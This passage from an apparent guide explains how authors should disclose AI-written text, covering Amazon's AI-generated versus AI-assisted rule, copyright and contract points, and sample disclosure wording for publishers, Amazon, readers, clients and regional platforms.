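Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated text but not AI-assisted text. Text is AI-generated if a model wrote it, even if the author then edited it substantially. It is AI-assisted if the author wrote it and used a model to refine it or correct errors.

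Whether an author has to tell Amazon about a model's text depends on who wrote the first draft, not on how much of the model's wording survives. An author who rewrites nine-tenths of a model's chapter has to report it, while one who writes a chapter and has a model polish a third of the words may not have to, even though more of the model's wording remains. The first author would probably own most of the chapter's expression under US copyright law, so answering yes on Amazon's form doesn't concede that nobody owns the book.

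Coral Hart, who claims to have written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, tells other authors who use AI to keep quiet about it. Readers' hostility makes that advice understandable, but anyone who follows it on Amazon's form gives a false answer to the company that sells the book and controls the account.

### Wording for each audience

The consultant can't use one statement everywhere, because a publisher needs word counts and a reader doesn't. The last three examples below concern articles, and the rest concern her 60,000-word book. All the examples assume that she has done the checks they mention.

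| Audience | What she could write |
|---|---|
| Book publisher, before signing | "A language model wrote the twelve project accounts at the ends of the chapters, about 12,000 of the book's 60,000 words. I selected and checked them. I wrote the rest." |
| Amazon, if she publishes the book herself | Yes to AI-generated text, in some sections, with little or no editing |
| Readers, in the foreword | "ChatGPT wrote the project accounts that end each chapter. I chose them and checked them against published sources. I wrote everything else, and I am responsible for the whole book." |
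| A client receiving an article | "ChatGPT drafted this article. I rewrote the introduction and checked every figure against its source. You may not be able to stop others from copying the parts I left unchanged." |
| European readers of an unreviewed article on a public matter | "AI generated this article", above the first paragraph |
| A Chinese platform | The platform's own AI label, with "This article contains AI-generated text" at the top |

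The Copyright Office and academic journals have their own rules, and her statements to them should match these.

Disclosing the use of a language model doesn't excuse copyright infringement or defamation, and it doesn't by itself change a contract. If the consultant has already signed a warranty that she wrote the entire book, a disclosure in the foreword would be an admission that she broke it, so she should first tell the publisher and get an exception in writing.
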